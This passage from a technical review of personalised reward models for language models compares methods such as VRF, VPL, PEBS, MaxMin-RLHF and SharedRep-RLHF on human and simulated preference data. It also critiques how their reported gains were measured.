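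The main experiments on the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues also have no human test labels. The annotators were rule-based users or reward models, and the test annotators were always new to the model. With ten choices from each new rule-based user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their preferences. Retraining the last layer of the single model did not improve its accuracy, and two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompts. When reward models served as annotators, the reward-feature model matched or beat the single model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues show those results in charts, without figures in points.

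### Variational Reward Factorization

The 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* is the most useful of these studies for estimating the gain on new users, because it tests on the original human choices in both PRISM and TL;DR and separates users who were in the training data from those who weren't. Its method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), also writes a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, but it accounts for uncertainty about the user when estimating the weights.

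An encoder turns each of a user's earlier comparisons into a normal distribution, whose spread is large when the comparison says little. VRF merges these distributions by weighting each one by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so an ambiguous comparison counts for less and the user's distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each of the K shared rewards has a distribution of its own in the same space. The closer the user's distribution lies to that of reward k, the larger the weight wₖ. If Δₖ is the difference between the two responses under reward k, the predicted probability is

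P(a ≻ b | user) = σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) ), with μ = Σₖ wₖΔₖ and s² = Σₖ wₖ(Δₖ − μ)²

The denominator is larger when the rewards relevant to this user disagree. For example, if two equally weighted rewards give differences of 2 and −1, then μ is 0.5, and the denominator lowers the predicted probability from 62% to 59%. The denominator can't change which response the model picks, but it changes what the model learns, because pairs on which the rewards conflict affect training less.

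The figures below are pair accuracies in per cent for users not seen in training, averaged over five runs. The backbone is a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the TL;DR test, each training user contributed 150 comparisons. LoRe is another method that combines shared rewards with personal weights.

| Method | TL;DR, new users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 60.2 ± 0.9 |
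| VPL | 56.7 ± 0.3 | 58.8 ± 1.0 |
| PAL | 60.6 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.9 |
| LoRe | 61.0 ± 0.7 | 59.7 ± 0.9 |
| VRF | 62.4 ± 1.1 | 61.6 ± 0.5 |

VRF gained 2.0 points over the single reward model on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. For users who were in the training data, the gains were similar, at 1.8 and 2.1 points. The other personalised methods stayed within a point of the single model or fell below it. On Personal-LLM, where the users are reward models, VRF's gain across all users was 4.9 points when their tastes were most diverse and 1.9 when they were nearly uniform. The gains on human data are therefore close to those for constructed users who mostly agree.

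Some of this gain may not come from knowing the user. VRF's lead over PAL on PRISM was largest, 1.9 points, when each new user had supplied only one comparison, and one noisy choice is very little evidence about a person. The lead there is more likely to come from the shared rewards or from the way the loss handles ambiguous pairs. Giving VRF another user's comparisons at test time would show how much of the gain depends on knowing the user.

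The gain also depends on particular parts of VRF's design. Without the adjusted loss, VRF's overall accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the single model's 60.1%. Removing a term that keeps the K shared rewards apart had the same effect. VRF also has several settings that the single model lacks, including the number of shared rewards (K), the strength of its regularisation and the margin between rewards. The researchers tuned the rival methods by their original protocols, so the methods may not have had the same number of tuning trials. A gain of 1.4 points is about as large as the advantage one of two equally good methods would get from trying ten random settings.

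VRF improved the predicted probabilities more clearly than it improved accuracy. On PRISM, the cross-entropy loss fell from 0.686 with the single model to 0.635 with VRF. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the single model barely beat that baseline, even though it picked the right response 60% of the time. On TL;DR with 100 comparisons per training user, the single model's loss was 0.757, which is worse than always predicting 50%. Losses like these mean that the single model was overconfident. Dividing all its rewards by one well-chosen constant would reduce the overconfidence without any personalisation and without changing which responses it picks. It is unclear how much of VRF's improvement in likelihood would remain after that correction.

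### Gains on human labels only

The last table leaves out every result with simulated labels. It uses the 8B models for the filtered benchmark. "Partly new" means that the test users' earlier choices were in the single model's training data, without identifiers. VPL beat its single-model baseline by 25 points on its own constructed users, but it never beats that baseline in this table.

| Human choices | Test annotators | Single reward model | VPL (points) | PAL (points) | Best personalised result (points) |
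|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, five annotators | in training | 64% | 0 | – | Personalized RM, +4 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training user | new | 60.4% | −3.7 | +0.2 | VRF, +2.0 |
| PRISM | new | 60.2% | −1.4 | +0.6 | VRF, +1.4 |
| PRISM, filtered | partly new | 64.3% | −6.1 | −10.1 | SynthesizeMe persona, −1.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | partly new | 68.3% | −13.4 | −11.6 | SynthesizeMe persona and examples, +1.4 |

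## How much of the gain comes from knowing who the annotator is

On choices made by real people, the best personalised models beat a single reward model by one to four points of pair accuracy. But they had information about the annotator that the single model lacked, such as an identifier or some earlier choices. A simpler model with the same information might have gained as much, so the improvement may come from the information rather than from the mixture or latent variable.

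### What a model can know about an annotator

| Information | Does it help with a new annotator? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, only which item won | No | models that rank a fixed list of items |
| The prompt | As far as prompts reflect taste | single reward models |
| An annotator identifier | No | Personalized RM |
| Labelled examples, meaning the annotator's earlier choices | Yes, once there are some | VPL, VRF |
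| A profile or stated criterion | Yes | SynthesizeMe, MiCRo |

Let S be the accuracy of a single reward model and M the accuracy of a mixture or latent-variable model. Then

value of the information = S(informed) − S(uninformed)

value of the structure = M(informed) − S(informed)

Most published gains are M(informed) − S(uninformed), which adds the gain from the information to the gain from the model's structure. Separating them requires measuring S(informed), and the few studies that did so got different answers. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a single model with the criterion in its input, and it predicted almost every RPR choice, so the information accounted for nearly all the possible gain. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment with rule-based users, ten choices from each user helped the reward-feature model but not the retrained single model, so the gain depended on the model's structure.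 Both results come from constructed preferences. With real people, the personas of Ryan and colleagues hardly changed a fine-tuned single model's accuracy.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment on the five TL;DR annotators, one method was a single model with the user's identifier written before the prompt. It scored no more than 65%, while Personalized RM, which had the same identifiers, scored 68%. This suggests that Personalized RM's structure adds at least three points, but the single model may have made no use of the identifier, as apparently happened on P-SOUPS. A fair test needs a simple model that does use the identifier.

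### One reward with a reliability for each annotator

The smallest addition to a single reward model is one number per annotator:

P(a ≻ b | annotator j) = σ(β_j (r(a) − r(b)))

All annotators share the reward r, and β_j is annotator j's reliability, which is zero for someone who clicks at random. Although β_j can improve the likelihood, multiplying r(a) − r(b) by a positive β_j doesn't change its sign, so the model predicts the same favourite for everyone.

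A reliability model, which fits a separate β for each annotator, can still raise pair accuracy by improving the estimate of the shared reward r. Suppose the true rewards of responses a, b and c are 1, 2 and 0. A careful annotator with β = 2 compares only a with c, and picks a 88% of the time. A hurried annotator with β = 0.5 compares only b with c, and picks b 73% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices puts a 2 above c and b only 1 above c, so it wrongly ranks a above b. If the two annotators have also judged some of the same pairs, the reliability model can estimate that the hurried one is noisier and correct the order. The corrected ranking is the same for every annotator. Near a tie, the information a comparison carries about r is proportional to β², so the hurried annotator's choices count for a sixteenth as much as the careful one's.

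A negative β changes this, because it reverses the favourite. Ada and Ben, who disagree on every pair in the earlier example, would fit this model exactly, with Ben's β equal to minus Ada's. One shared reward would then predict both of them as well as a perfect mixture could. This works only because their tastes are exact opposites. If they agreed on 70% of pairs, no single β could describe Ben. In this literature a negative β also usually marks an "adversarial" worker, which treats Ben's taste as a fault. But reversing the sign of r and of every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the formula gives no basis for deciding who is right.

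Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fitted this model to two sets of crowd workers' comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces looked older. In the other, 624 workers made about 11,800 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the rewards, because the likelihood has no simple shape in both together. They compared it with a plain Bradley–Terry model and with Crowd-BT, an older method that uses the same worker identifiers in a different formula:

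P(a ≻ b | annotator j) = η_j σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − η_j) σ(r(b) − r(a))

This is a small mixture reward model with two components, the reward r and its negative, and a separate weight η_j for each worker. "Accuracy" below is the percentage of item pairs that the fitted rewards put in the right order, judged by the people's real ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
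|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| Crowd-BT, a two-part mixture | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| BoRaEM, one reward with reliabilities | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Knowing which worker made each choice added 0.2 points on faces and between 1.5 and 2 points on passages. Mixture and reliability models differed by less than half a point, and each did better on one of the two datasets. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the plain model's performance fell substantially and the reliability models did best. Reliability is therefore worth modelling where many annotators are careless. But these comparisons have right answers, and preferences between chatbot responses often don't, so modelling reliability there could discount a minority's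 tastes as noise.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models. They predict the reliability β from the annotator's profile, without an identifier, so the model can also handle new people whose profiles are available. They trained on 42,306 pairs from the first turns of PRISM conversations, with eleven facts about each person, including age, education, religion and familiarity with language models. The reward and the reliability are each linear in fixed features, and the algorithm alternates gradient steps between the two. People aged 55 to 64 had a reliability 0.28 higher than the reference group, and people somewhat familiar with language models had one 0.20 higher, while fluent English added only 0.009.

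All these effects are statistically significant by their calculation, but the confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 42,306 pairs as independent, although about 1,500 people supplied them and many pairs share a rating. Liu, Lu and Sun used their 20% test split to choose the training settings, and their main experiments do not compare the model's pair accuracy with that of a reward model that has one scale for everyone. The experiments do show a benefit from knowing how uncertain the reward is. In best-of-n sampling, choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound usually earned a better score from a separate reward model than choosing the one with the highest estimated reward. Both methods used the same fitted reward, so the comparison doesn't measure what the annotator profiles contributed.

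### Correcting each person's rating scale

In datasets of ratings such as PRISM, people use the scale differently. One person gives a passable answer 40 out of 100 and another gives it 70. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, keeps one shared reward model and corrects for these habits afterwards:

rating = m_j · r + c_j + noise

The slope m_j is the number of rating points that person j adds for one unit of reward, and the offset c_j is the rating the person gives when the reward is zero. The simple way to estimate them is to fit a straight line to each person's ratings. With few ratings, such a line mostly follows noise, so PEBS pulls each estimate toward the population average:

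corrected estimate = ω · (the person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (the population's estimate), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. On PRISM, Raj estimated a between-person variance of about 116 for offsets (a standard deviation of nearly 11 rating points) and residual noise of 23.5 points. After five ratings, V is about 110 and ω about 0.5. If those five ratings average 20 points above the pooled prediction, PEBS moves the person's offset up by about 10. With the same average gap after twenty ratings, the offset would move up by about 16.

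Raj trained the shared reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on pooled PRISM choices and tested the corrections on held-out ratings from 1,394 people. Raj measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of the error in a predicted rating.

| Correction | RMSE, in rating points | Change against one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
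| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Pair accuracy was 68.34% both with the shared line and with PEBS. Raj proves that the two accuracies must be equal whenever every corrected slope is positive, because a rising straight line never changes the order of two responses. On PRISM, one person's slope was slightly negative, but this didn't affect the figure. PEBS therefore uses annotator identifiers and clearly improves a measure of fit, but it is no better at choosing between responses.

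Most of the improvement comes from the offsets. Correcting them alone lowered the error by 7.5%, and it lowered the error even after Raj scrambled the reward scores so that they said nothing about the responses. What PEBS mostly learns is how generously each person rates, whatever they are rating. In a comparison by one person, the offset cancels:

(m_j r(a) + c_j) − (m_j r(b) + c_j) = m_j (r(a) − r(b))

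Raj also reports that the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, and attributes the drop to annotators with unusual offsets. But if both responses in a pair get the same person's correction, the offsets cancel, so any gain has to come from the slopes. This leaves the reliability model, with the slope in place of β_j. The median change in loss was close to zero, so a minority of pairs accounts for the average drop.

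The gain also depends on how the test splits each person's ratings. It is 8.6% when Raj splits them at random, 7.6% when he tests on the most recent ratings, and 5.9% when he withholds a whole conversation. About a third of the random-split gain therefore disappears when the model can't see other ratings from the same conversation. The correction hurts at around three ratings per person and starts to help at five.

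Raj compared PEBS with P-GenRM under the whole-conversation test. P-GenRM assigns users to learned prototypes, much as a mixture assigns them to types, and fits a line for each prototype. It lowered the error by 8.1%, against 5.9% for PEBS. This favours the richer structure by about half a rating point on the 100-point scale, although P-GenRM also uses a different kind of reward model and more computation at test time. The comparison again measures rating error, not how often either method picks the response a person prefers.

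Profiles were a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency predicted the slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, and it explained under 2% of the variation. This doesn't fit well with the age effects that Liu, Lu and Sun found in the same dataset. The two models measure slightly different things, since a reliability depends on a person's noise as well as their slope, but the doubtful confidence intervals could also explain part of the difference.

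Raj also relabelled the training pairs with the corrected reward and trained new language models on them. Pair accuracy on people absent from training rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another, far more than any gain from personalisation on PRISM. These people had no corrections of their own, so the gain can't come from knowing who they are. If the relabelling marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, the uncorrected reward would give practically the same labels for each person. The improvement would then come from replacing inconsistent human choices with a model's consistent ones. Relabelling with the uncorrected reward would test this.

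### One model that reads a user's choices

A single network can also take a user's earlier choices as part of its input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, that does this. Each earlier comparison l becomes a vector Δₗ, the difference between the features of the two responses, with a label zₗ of +1 or −1 for which one the user chose. The model averages the products, v = (1/N) Σₗ zₗ Δₗ, and predicts the next choice as

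P = σ(vᵀ U Δ_new)

The model learns only the matrix U, which is the same for every user. The vector v has the same role as z in VPL, but the model has no separate encoder to produce it and no list of types. A mixture with K rewards has to describe a new user as a blend of the types it found in training, while this model can represent any direction of taste that its features allow. The researchers argue that separate rewards for predefined groups need retraining when a new kind of person arrives. This objection is fair for fixed groups but weaker for latent-variable models, which also adapt to a new user based on that user's choices.

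Their main theorem states that, even with unlimited examples, this transformer will predict wrong probabilities for some users. For example, with one feature whose difference is always +1 or −1, the average v for a user with true weight θ approaches tanh(θ/2), which flattens out as θ grows. It is 0.46 for θ = 1, 0.76 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 4. Multiplying by a constant U can't turn all three back into 1, 2 and 4. A U that is exact for θ = 2 gives about 1.2 for θ = 1 and 2.5 for θ = 4, so the model is overconfident about people with weak preferences and underconfident about people with strong ones.

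The researchers propose adding response time, since psychological models of decision-making predict that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Their theorem covers only one layer with a restricted form of attention and a fixed linear decoder, although they describe adaptation from binary choices as impossible even for expressive transformers. When the feature differences vary in every direction, as the paper assumes, each θ produces a different average v, so a non-linear decoder could recover the user's weights from binary choices alone. Ordinary logistic regression does so with enough data. The theorem is also about predicting probabilities, and in the one-feature example the predicted favourite is still right for all three users on every pair.

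This design is a natural candidate for the informed single model in a test that separates the effect of information from the effect of structure, because one network gets exactly the same choices as input that VPL or VRF would. If the network also got response times, the comparison would be unfair, since a mixture without them would have less information.

### Tests that isolate personal taste

Shuffling the annotator identifiers is the cleanest way to measure how much a model gains from knowing who the annotator is. The training comparisons stay the same, but the identifiers are reassigned at random, so each one covers a mix of many people's choices. The retrained model has the same number of parameters, loss and tuning as before, but it can't learn anything about individual annotators. The difference in performance between the models with real and shuffled identifiers is the gain from knowing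 who is choosing. If the shuffled model still beats a plain single model, its lead comes from extra capacity, a better loss or more careful tuning.

In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts, so a user's earlier choices reveal what they ask about as well as what they prefer. Shuffling identifiers only among people who asked about similar things would remove the information about their preferences but not about their subjects.

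Swapping at test time needs no retraining. The researcher gives the trained model another person's examples, or scores one person's choices with another person's model. This exaggerates the benefit of knowing the annotator, because a model with the wrong information can do worse than one with no information, which follows the majority view. In the earlier population, 60% of people belong to one type, the types disagree on 30% of pairs, and 10% of labels are flipped. The best single model scores 80.4% there, and a model that knows each user's type scores 90.0%. With a random person's examples, the second model has the right type only 52% of the time and scores 78.5%. The swap therefore lowers accuracy by 11.5 points, although knowing the user's type adds only 9.6 points over the single model. If the two types were equally common and the swap always supplied the wrong one, the drop would be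 twice the gain. Poddar and colleagues ran a test of this kind by flipping half the context labels, and VPL then did no better than the single model.

Testing on held-out annotators, as in the VRF paper, shows whether a model merely memorised the annotators it was trained on. It can't show whether VRF's gain comes from modelling annotators' tastes or from capacity or tuning, because VRF differs from its single-model baseline in all three. Withholding whole conversations, as Raj did, also checks whether the model has merely learned a person's mood or topic in one conversation.

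### Matched and mismatched reward models in TIGER

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the mismatched-model test in *TIGER*, their paper on a system that generates research ideas to suit a particular researcher's taste. Two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Gu and colleagues trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model for each rater on 320 of the requests and tested all five models on the remaining 80. The table gives pair accuracy in per cent, leaving out pairs the rater scored equally.

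| Ratings to predict | Terra's model | Gemini's model | Haiku's model | PhD 1's model | PhD 2's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 83.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Haiku | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |

Each rater's own model did best on that rater's ratings. The large gaps are between people and language models, but they don't measure taste alone, because the models trained on language-model ratings also received a literature review that the human-trained models did not. The two PhD researchers' models received the same ideas in the same format, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem. PhD 1's model beat PhD 2's by 1.9 points on PhD 1's ratings, and PhD 2's model beat PhD 1's by 5.3 points on PhD 2's ratings.

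These gaps average 3.6 points, but they overstate what either researcher would gain from having their own reward model instead of one fitted to both researchers' ratings. By the argument about swaps, an ideal pooled model would score about halfway between the matched and mismatched models, so the gain would be about 1.8 points. Gu and colleagues did not train a pooled model, but it would have twice as many ratings to learn from, so its disadvantage might be smaller still.

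The way they chose the final models also favors the matched ones. They kept the version of each model that best predicted its own rater on the 80 test requests, then reported accuracy on those same requests. PhD 1's model was therefore chosen using the PhD 1 ratings it was tested on, while PhD 2's model was chosen using PhD 2's. With at most ten pairs per request, a gap of 1.9 points is no more than 15 pairs, so this selection could account for a good part of the gap.

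Some of the differences between models may come from how easy each rater's scores are to learn. On Haiku's ratings, Terra's model was 9.0 points worse than Haiku's own. On Terra's ratings, Haiku's model was only half a point worse than Terra's own. If the two raters differed only in taste, the gaps would be much closer in size. Terra's ratings may be noisier, which would limit every model's accuracy on them and also make Terra's model worse at predicting what the other two language models prefer. Researchers who run a mismatched test should therefore report it in both directions, since one direction alone can greatly overstate or understate the difference in taste.

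Gu and colleagues also used the reward models to train an idea generator for each rater. In all six pairings, the language-model raters preferred the generator trained for them to one trained for another rater, which won between 3% and 37% of 30 comparisons. The PhD researchers compared their own generators only with GPT-4.1, and the generators won 19 of 30 comparisons in one case and 17 of 30 in the other. Chance alone would give 19 or more wins about one time in ten, and a win over GPT-4.1 could reflect ideas that anyone would prefer.

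### What is left for the structure

On human choices, the structure of a mixture or latent-variable model seems to add between zero and about three points of pair accuracy. The evidence for the upper figure is weak, because it comes from Personalized RM's lead over a single model with the same annotator identifiers, tested on only five annotators who were all in the training data. On people new to the model, VRF led the next best personalised method by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 0.8 on PRISM when both had the same earlier choices available. On the crowd workers' data, a small mixture and a single reward with worker reliabilities were within half a point of each other.

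A direct measurement would take four training runs on the same human dataset, from the same pretrained network and with the same tuning budget. Two runs would train a single network that reads a user's earlier choices, and two would train a mixture or latent-variable model that reads the same choices. One run of each kind would use real annotator identifiers and the other shuffled ones, and all four would be tested on annotators absent from training. None of the experiments on human choices described above includes the shuffled runs. If two models pick different responses on a tenth of the pairs, establishing a one-point difference at three standard errors takes about 9,000 independent test pairs, and more when each person supplies many of them. Liu, Lu and Sun got 42,306 pairs from the first turns of PRISM conversations, so a fifth of the participants would supply only about 8,500, and those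 pairs are not independent.

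## Policies trained on these rewards and tested in simulation

Users see the policy's responses, so a gain in the reward model's pair accuracy matters only if it leads to a better policy. Developers who have several reward functions, or one that depends on a user variable, can train a policy in three ways.

Researchers can train one policy for each type of user, as Gu and colleagues did with a separate idea generator for each rater. This takes one training run per type, and choosing a policy for a user requires knowing their type.

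Researchers can also train one policy that takes the user variable z as an extra input. During training, the policy receives many values of z and is rewarded with r(s, z) for each. Poddar and colleagues trained VPL's policies this way. After training, VPL's encoder supplies z.

Finally, they can train one policy that knows nothing about the user and maximises the reward of the worst-off type:

maximise over π: minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

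Here rᵤ is the reward function of type u, y is the response that policy π gives to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from π₀. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues) proposed this max-min objective. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) kept it and changed how the reward functions learn from the data. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blends several reward functions into one score and trains an ordinary robot policy on it.

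Only the first two designs can give different answers to people with opposite tastes. The experiments also use different judges to evaluate the policy, none of them human.

| Experiment | Annotators | Judge of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| VPL, robot tasks | scripted users | the scripted user's true goal |
| MaxMin-RLHF, GPT-2 | a sentiment classifier and a length rule | the same two measures |
| MaxMin-RLHF, Tulu2-7B | GPT-4 with a written preference | GPT-4 |
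| SharedRep-RLHF | scoring programs | the same scores |
| PrefMoE | people | the simulator's own task score |

### VPL's robot tasks

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four simulated tasks. In the first, users guide a point through a maze to a goal of their favourite colour, with two or ten goals to choose from. In the second, a robot arm puts a box in one of two places on a table. In the third, a household robot moves a bowl to one of five places, such as a desk or the kitchen. In the fourth, the same kind of robot tidies a kitchen by sorting objects by the attribute the user cares about, such as function or material.

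Poddar and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons from scripted users. They then sampled values of z, used the reward model to score recorded behaviour for each value, and trained the policy on the scored behaviour with Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that needs no new trials. They compared VPL with a single reward model, DPL, and an oracle with access to every user's true reward.

In the maze, the policy trained with variational preference learning (VPL) came close to the oracle's success rate. In the table-top task, it put the box in the right place, while the policies trained with a single reward model or distributional preference learning (DPL) chose a place regardless of the user. VPL's policy also mostly found the right place for the bowl. Its accuracy at tidying depended on how many of the user's earlier choices it saw.

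By design, these tasks give a large advantage to any method that identifies the user. If all goals are equally popular, a policy without user information can succeed at most 50% of the time with two goals, 20% with five and 10% with ten. The tasks therefore resemble the language tests that keep only the pairs on which the types disagree. In the maze, the single model fell below even this limit. It averaged the users' tastes, and its policy converged on a goal that suited none of them, although always going to one of the two real goals would have satisfied about half. Some of VPL's lead in the maze comes from this failure.

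To put different users' rewards on a common scale before training one policy on them, Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user prefers this state to a sample of other states:

r′(s, z) = average over s′ of P(s ≻ s′ | z)

Rescaling replaces each state's learned reward with its Borda count for that user, which preserves the user's ranking of states. Suppose one user's learned reward is 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and another's is 2 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If half the sampled states are goals, the first user's rewards become 0.75 and 0.25, and the second user's become 0.69 and 0.31. Rescaling improved the policies, but the household tasks didn't need it because the robot makes a single decision there, so only the ranking matters.

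Poddar and colleagues also tested a way to choose which comparisons to show a new user. VPL's encoder gives a distribution over z, so they could pick the set expected to be most informative about z. The policy performed as well with these comparisons as with twice as many chosen at random.

### MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method on GPT-2, fine-tuned to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred the more positive of two reviews, as scored by a sentiment classifier, and 20% preferred the shorter one. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short ones.

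A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so this experiment shows that the max-min objective can find a good compromise when one exists. It doesn't test the case of people like Ada and Ben, who want opposite things.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and three pairs of user groups with opposing preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted answers an elementary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The other pairs contrasted concise with very informative answers, and friendly with unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a one-sentence description of each preference. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing.

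The mixture was trained by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to their choices and retraining each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators. This needs no group labels, only a record of which choices came from the same person. After four rounds, every annotator was assigned to the correct group. The policy was then trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using at each step the reward for whichever group currently scored lowest.

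Choosing the lowest-scoring group requires comparing rewards between groups, but pairwise choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. If the groups average 1.0 and 0.5, adding 1 to all of the second group's rewards makes the first group the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues point out this ambiguity and argue that their assumption of linear rewards removes it. Without such an assumption, which group counts as worst off depends partly on the arbitrary constants that training happens to produce.

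GPT-4 judged the policies on 50 prompts. The table gives each policy's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, with the majority group first and the minority second. The ratios compare the sizes of the two groups in the single model's training data.

| Tastes | MaxMin | Single model, 1:1 | Single model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
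| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues claim an average improvement of more than 16% in win rate, and of more than 33% for minority groups. Both figures are relative gains, and they match the most favourable of the twelve comparisons (three pairs of tastes at four ratios). In that comparison, the school-level and expert pair at 10:1, the minority's win rate rises from 45.1% to 60.0%, a relative gain of a third, or 14.9 points. The average of the two groups rises from 50.1% to 58.8%, a relative gain of 17%, or 8.7 points. None of the other eleven comparisons shows a relative gain of 16% in the average. Over all twelve, the mean gain is 4.9 points, with minorities gaining 8.6 points and majorities 1.2.

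Even these smaller figures probably favour MaxMin-RLHF. The paper reports one MaxMin result for each pair of tastes and describes the mixture's training users as coming equally from the two groups, so the comparable baseline is the single model at 1:1. Against that baseline, the mean gain is 2.9 points, with a range of 1.4 to 4.8. The paper gives no confidence intervals. A win rate from 50 comparisons has a standard error of about seven points, but some of the reported rates, such as 45.08%, can't come from 50 comparisons, so the number of judgements must have varied.

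No experiment separates the effect of the mixture from the effect of the max-min objective. Averaged over the three pairs of tastes and both groups in the table, the win rate is 50.2% for the single model at 10:1, 54.0% for the single model at 1:1, and 56.9% for MaxMin. Roughly 3.8 of the 6.7 points that MaxMin gains over the single model at 10:1 can therefore be had by giving both groups equal weight in a single reward model. The other 2.9 points come from the separate rewards and the max-min objective together.

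Giving the groups equal weight requires knowing which annotators belong to each, and the clustering step could identify them. Developers could then balance the groups and fit one reward model to the balanced data. Comparing a policy trained on that model with the max-min policy, and with one that maximises the average of the two learned rewards, would show what each part adds.

### Small groups and SharedRep-RLHF

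MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward function for each group, which works badly when the worst-off group is also small. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in a group's estimated reward shrinks with the square root of the number of choices from that group. A minority that supplies 1% of the data therefore has a reward estimate about ten times less precise than one fitted to all the data. The max-min objective makes this worse because it trains the policy on the lowest-scoring group's reward, which in this case is the least reliable estimate. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with smaller minorities, the minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF fell, and they came close to the majority's only when the minority's share was at least about 20%.

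Their remedy is a compromise between one reward for everyone and a separate reward for each group. A shared layer, trained on everyone's choices, turns the language model's features into K common traits, and each group has its own K weights on those traits. In the film-review task K is 2, so only two weights have to be learned from the minority's choices, instead of the 768 in an ordinary reward head on GPT-2.

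The published bound on a group's error can't hold for every group. It depends on the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the group, but the data can't determine the weights of a group with no annotations. The practical argument still holds, because estimating a few weights takes far less data than estimating hundreds.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each task they gave the groups something in common, without which a shared layer could not help. In the maths task, both groups cared a little about correctness, but the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority mostly about answers that ask guiding questions. The table gives the minority's win rate in per cent against a max-min policy trained directly on the true scores, so a policy that matched that policy would score about 50%.

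| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

SharedRep-RLHF's advertised gain of up to 20% in win rate over MaxMin is in percentage points, and it comes from the maths task with a 5% minority. MaxMin scores 15 points lower there than with a 1% minority, although more data about the minority should have helped, so an unlucky training run may explain part of the gap. On film reviews, the gain is between 0.8 and 7.5 points. On maths, SharedRep-RLHF scores 5.6 points below MaxMin when the minority's share is 15% and 8.9 points below when it is 20%, so sharing seems to help only where separate rewards lack data.

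The SharedRep-RLHF tests have no single-reward baseline, so they don't show whether the method beats one reward model fitted to everybody. With a 1% minority, a single model would probably do badly for that group, but a single model fitted with reweighted groups might not.

### PrefMoE and the number of annotators

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, one hundred crowd workers compared clips of simulated robots running or navigating a maze, and ten people compared clips of a robot arm handling objects. PrefMoE learned from these choices and scored a log of recorded behaviour. Implicit Q-Learning trained a policy on the scored log, and the simulator measured how well the policy did the task.

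PrefMoE has four reward functions, which Yuan and colleagues call experts, and a router that sets their weights for each clip. The score of a clip c is

R(c) = Σₖ gₖ(c) Rₖ(c)

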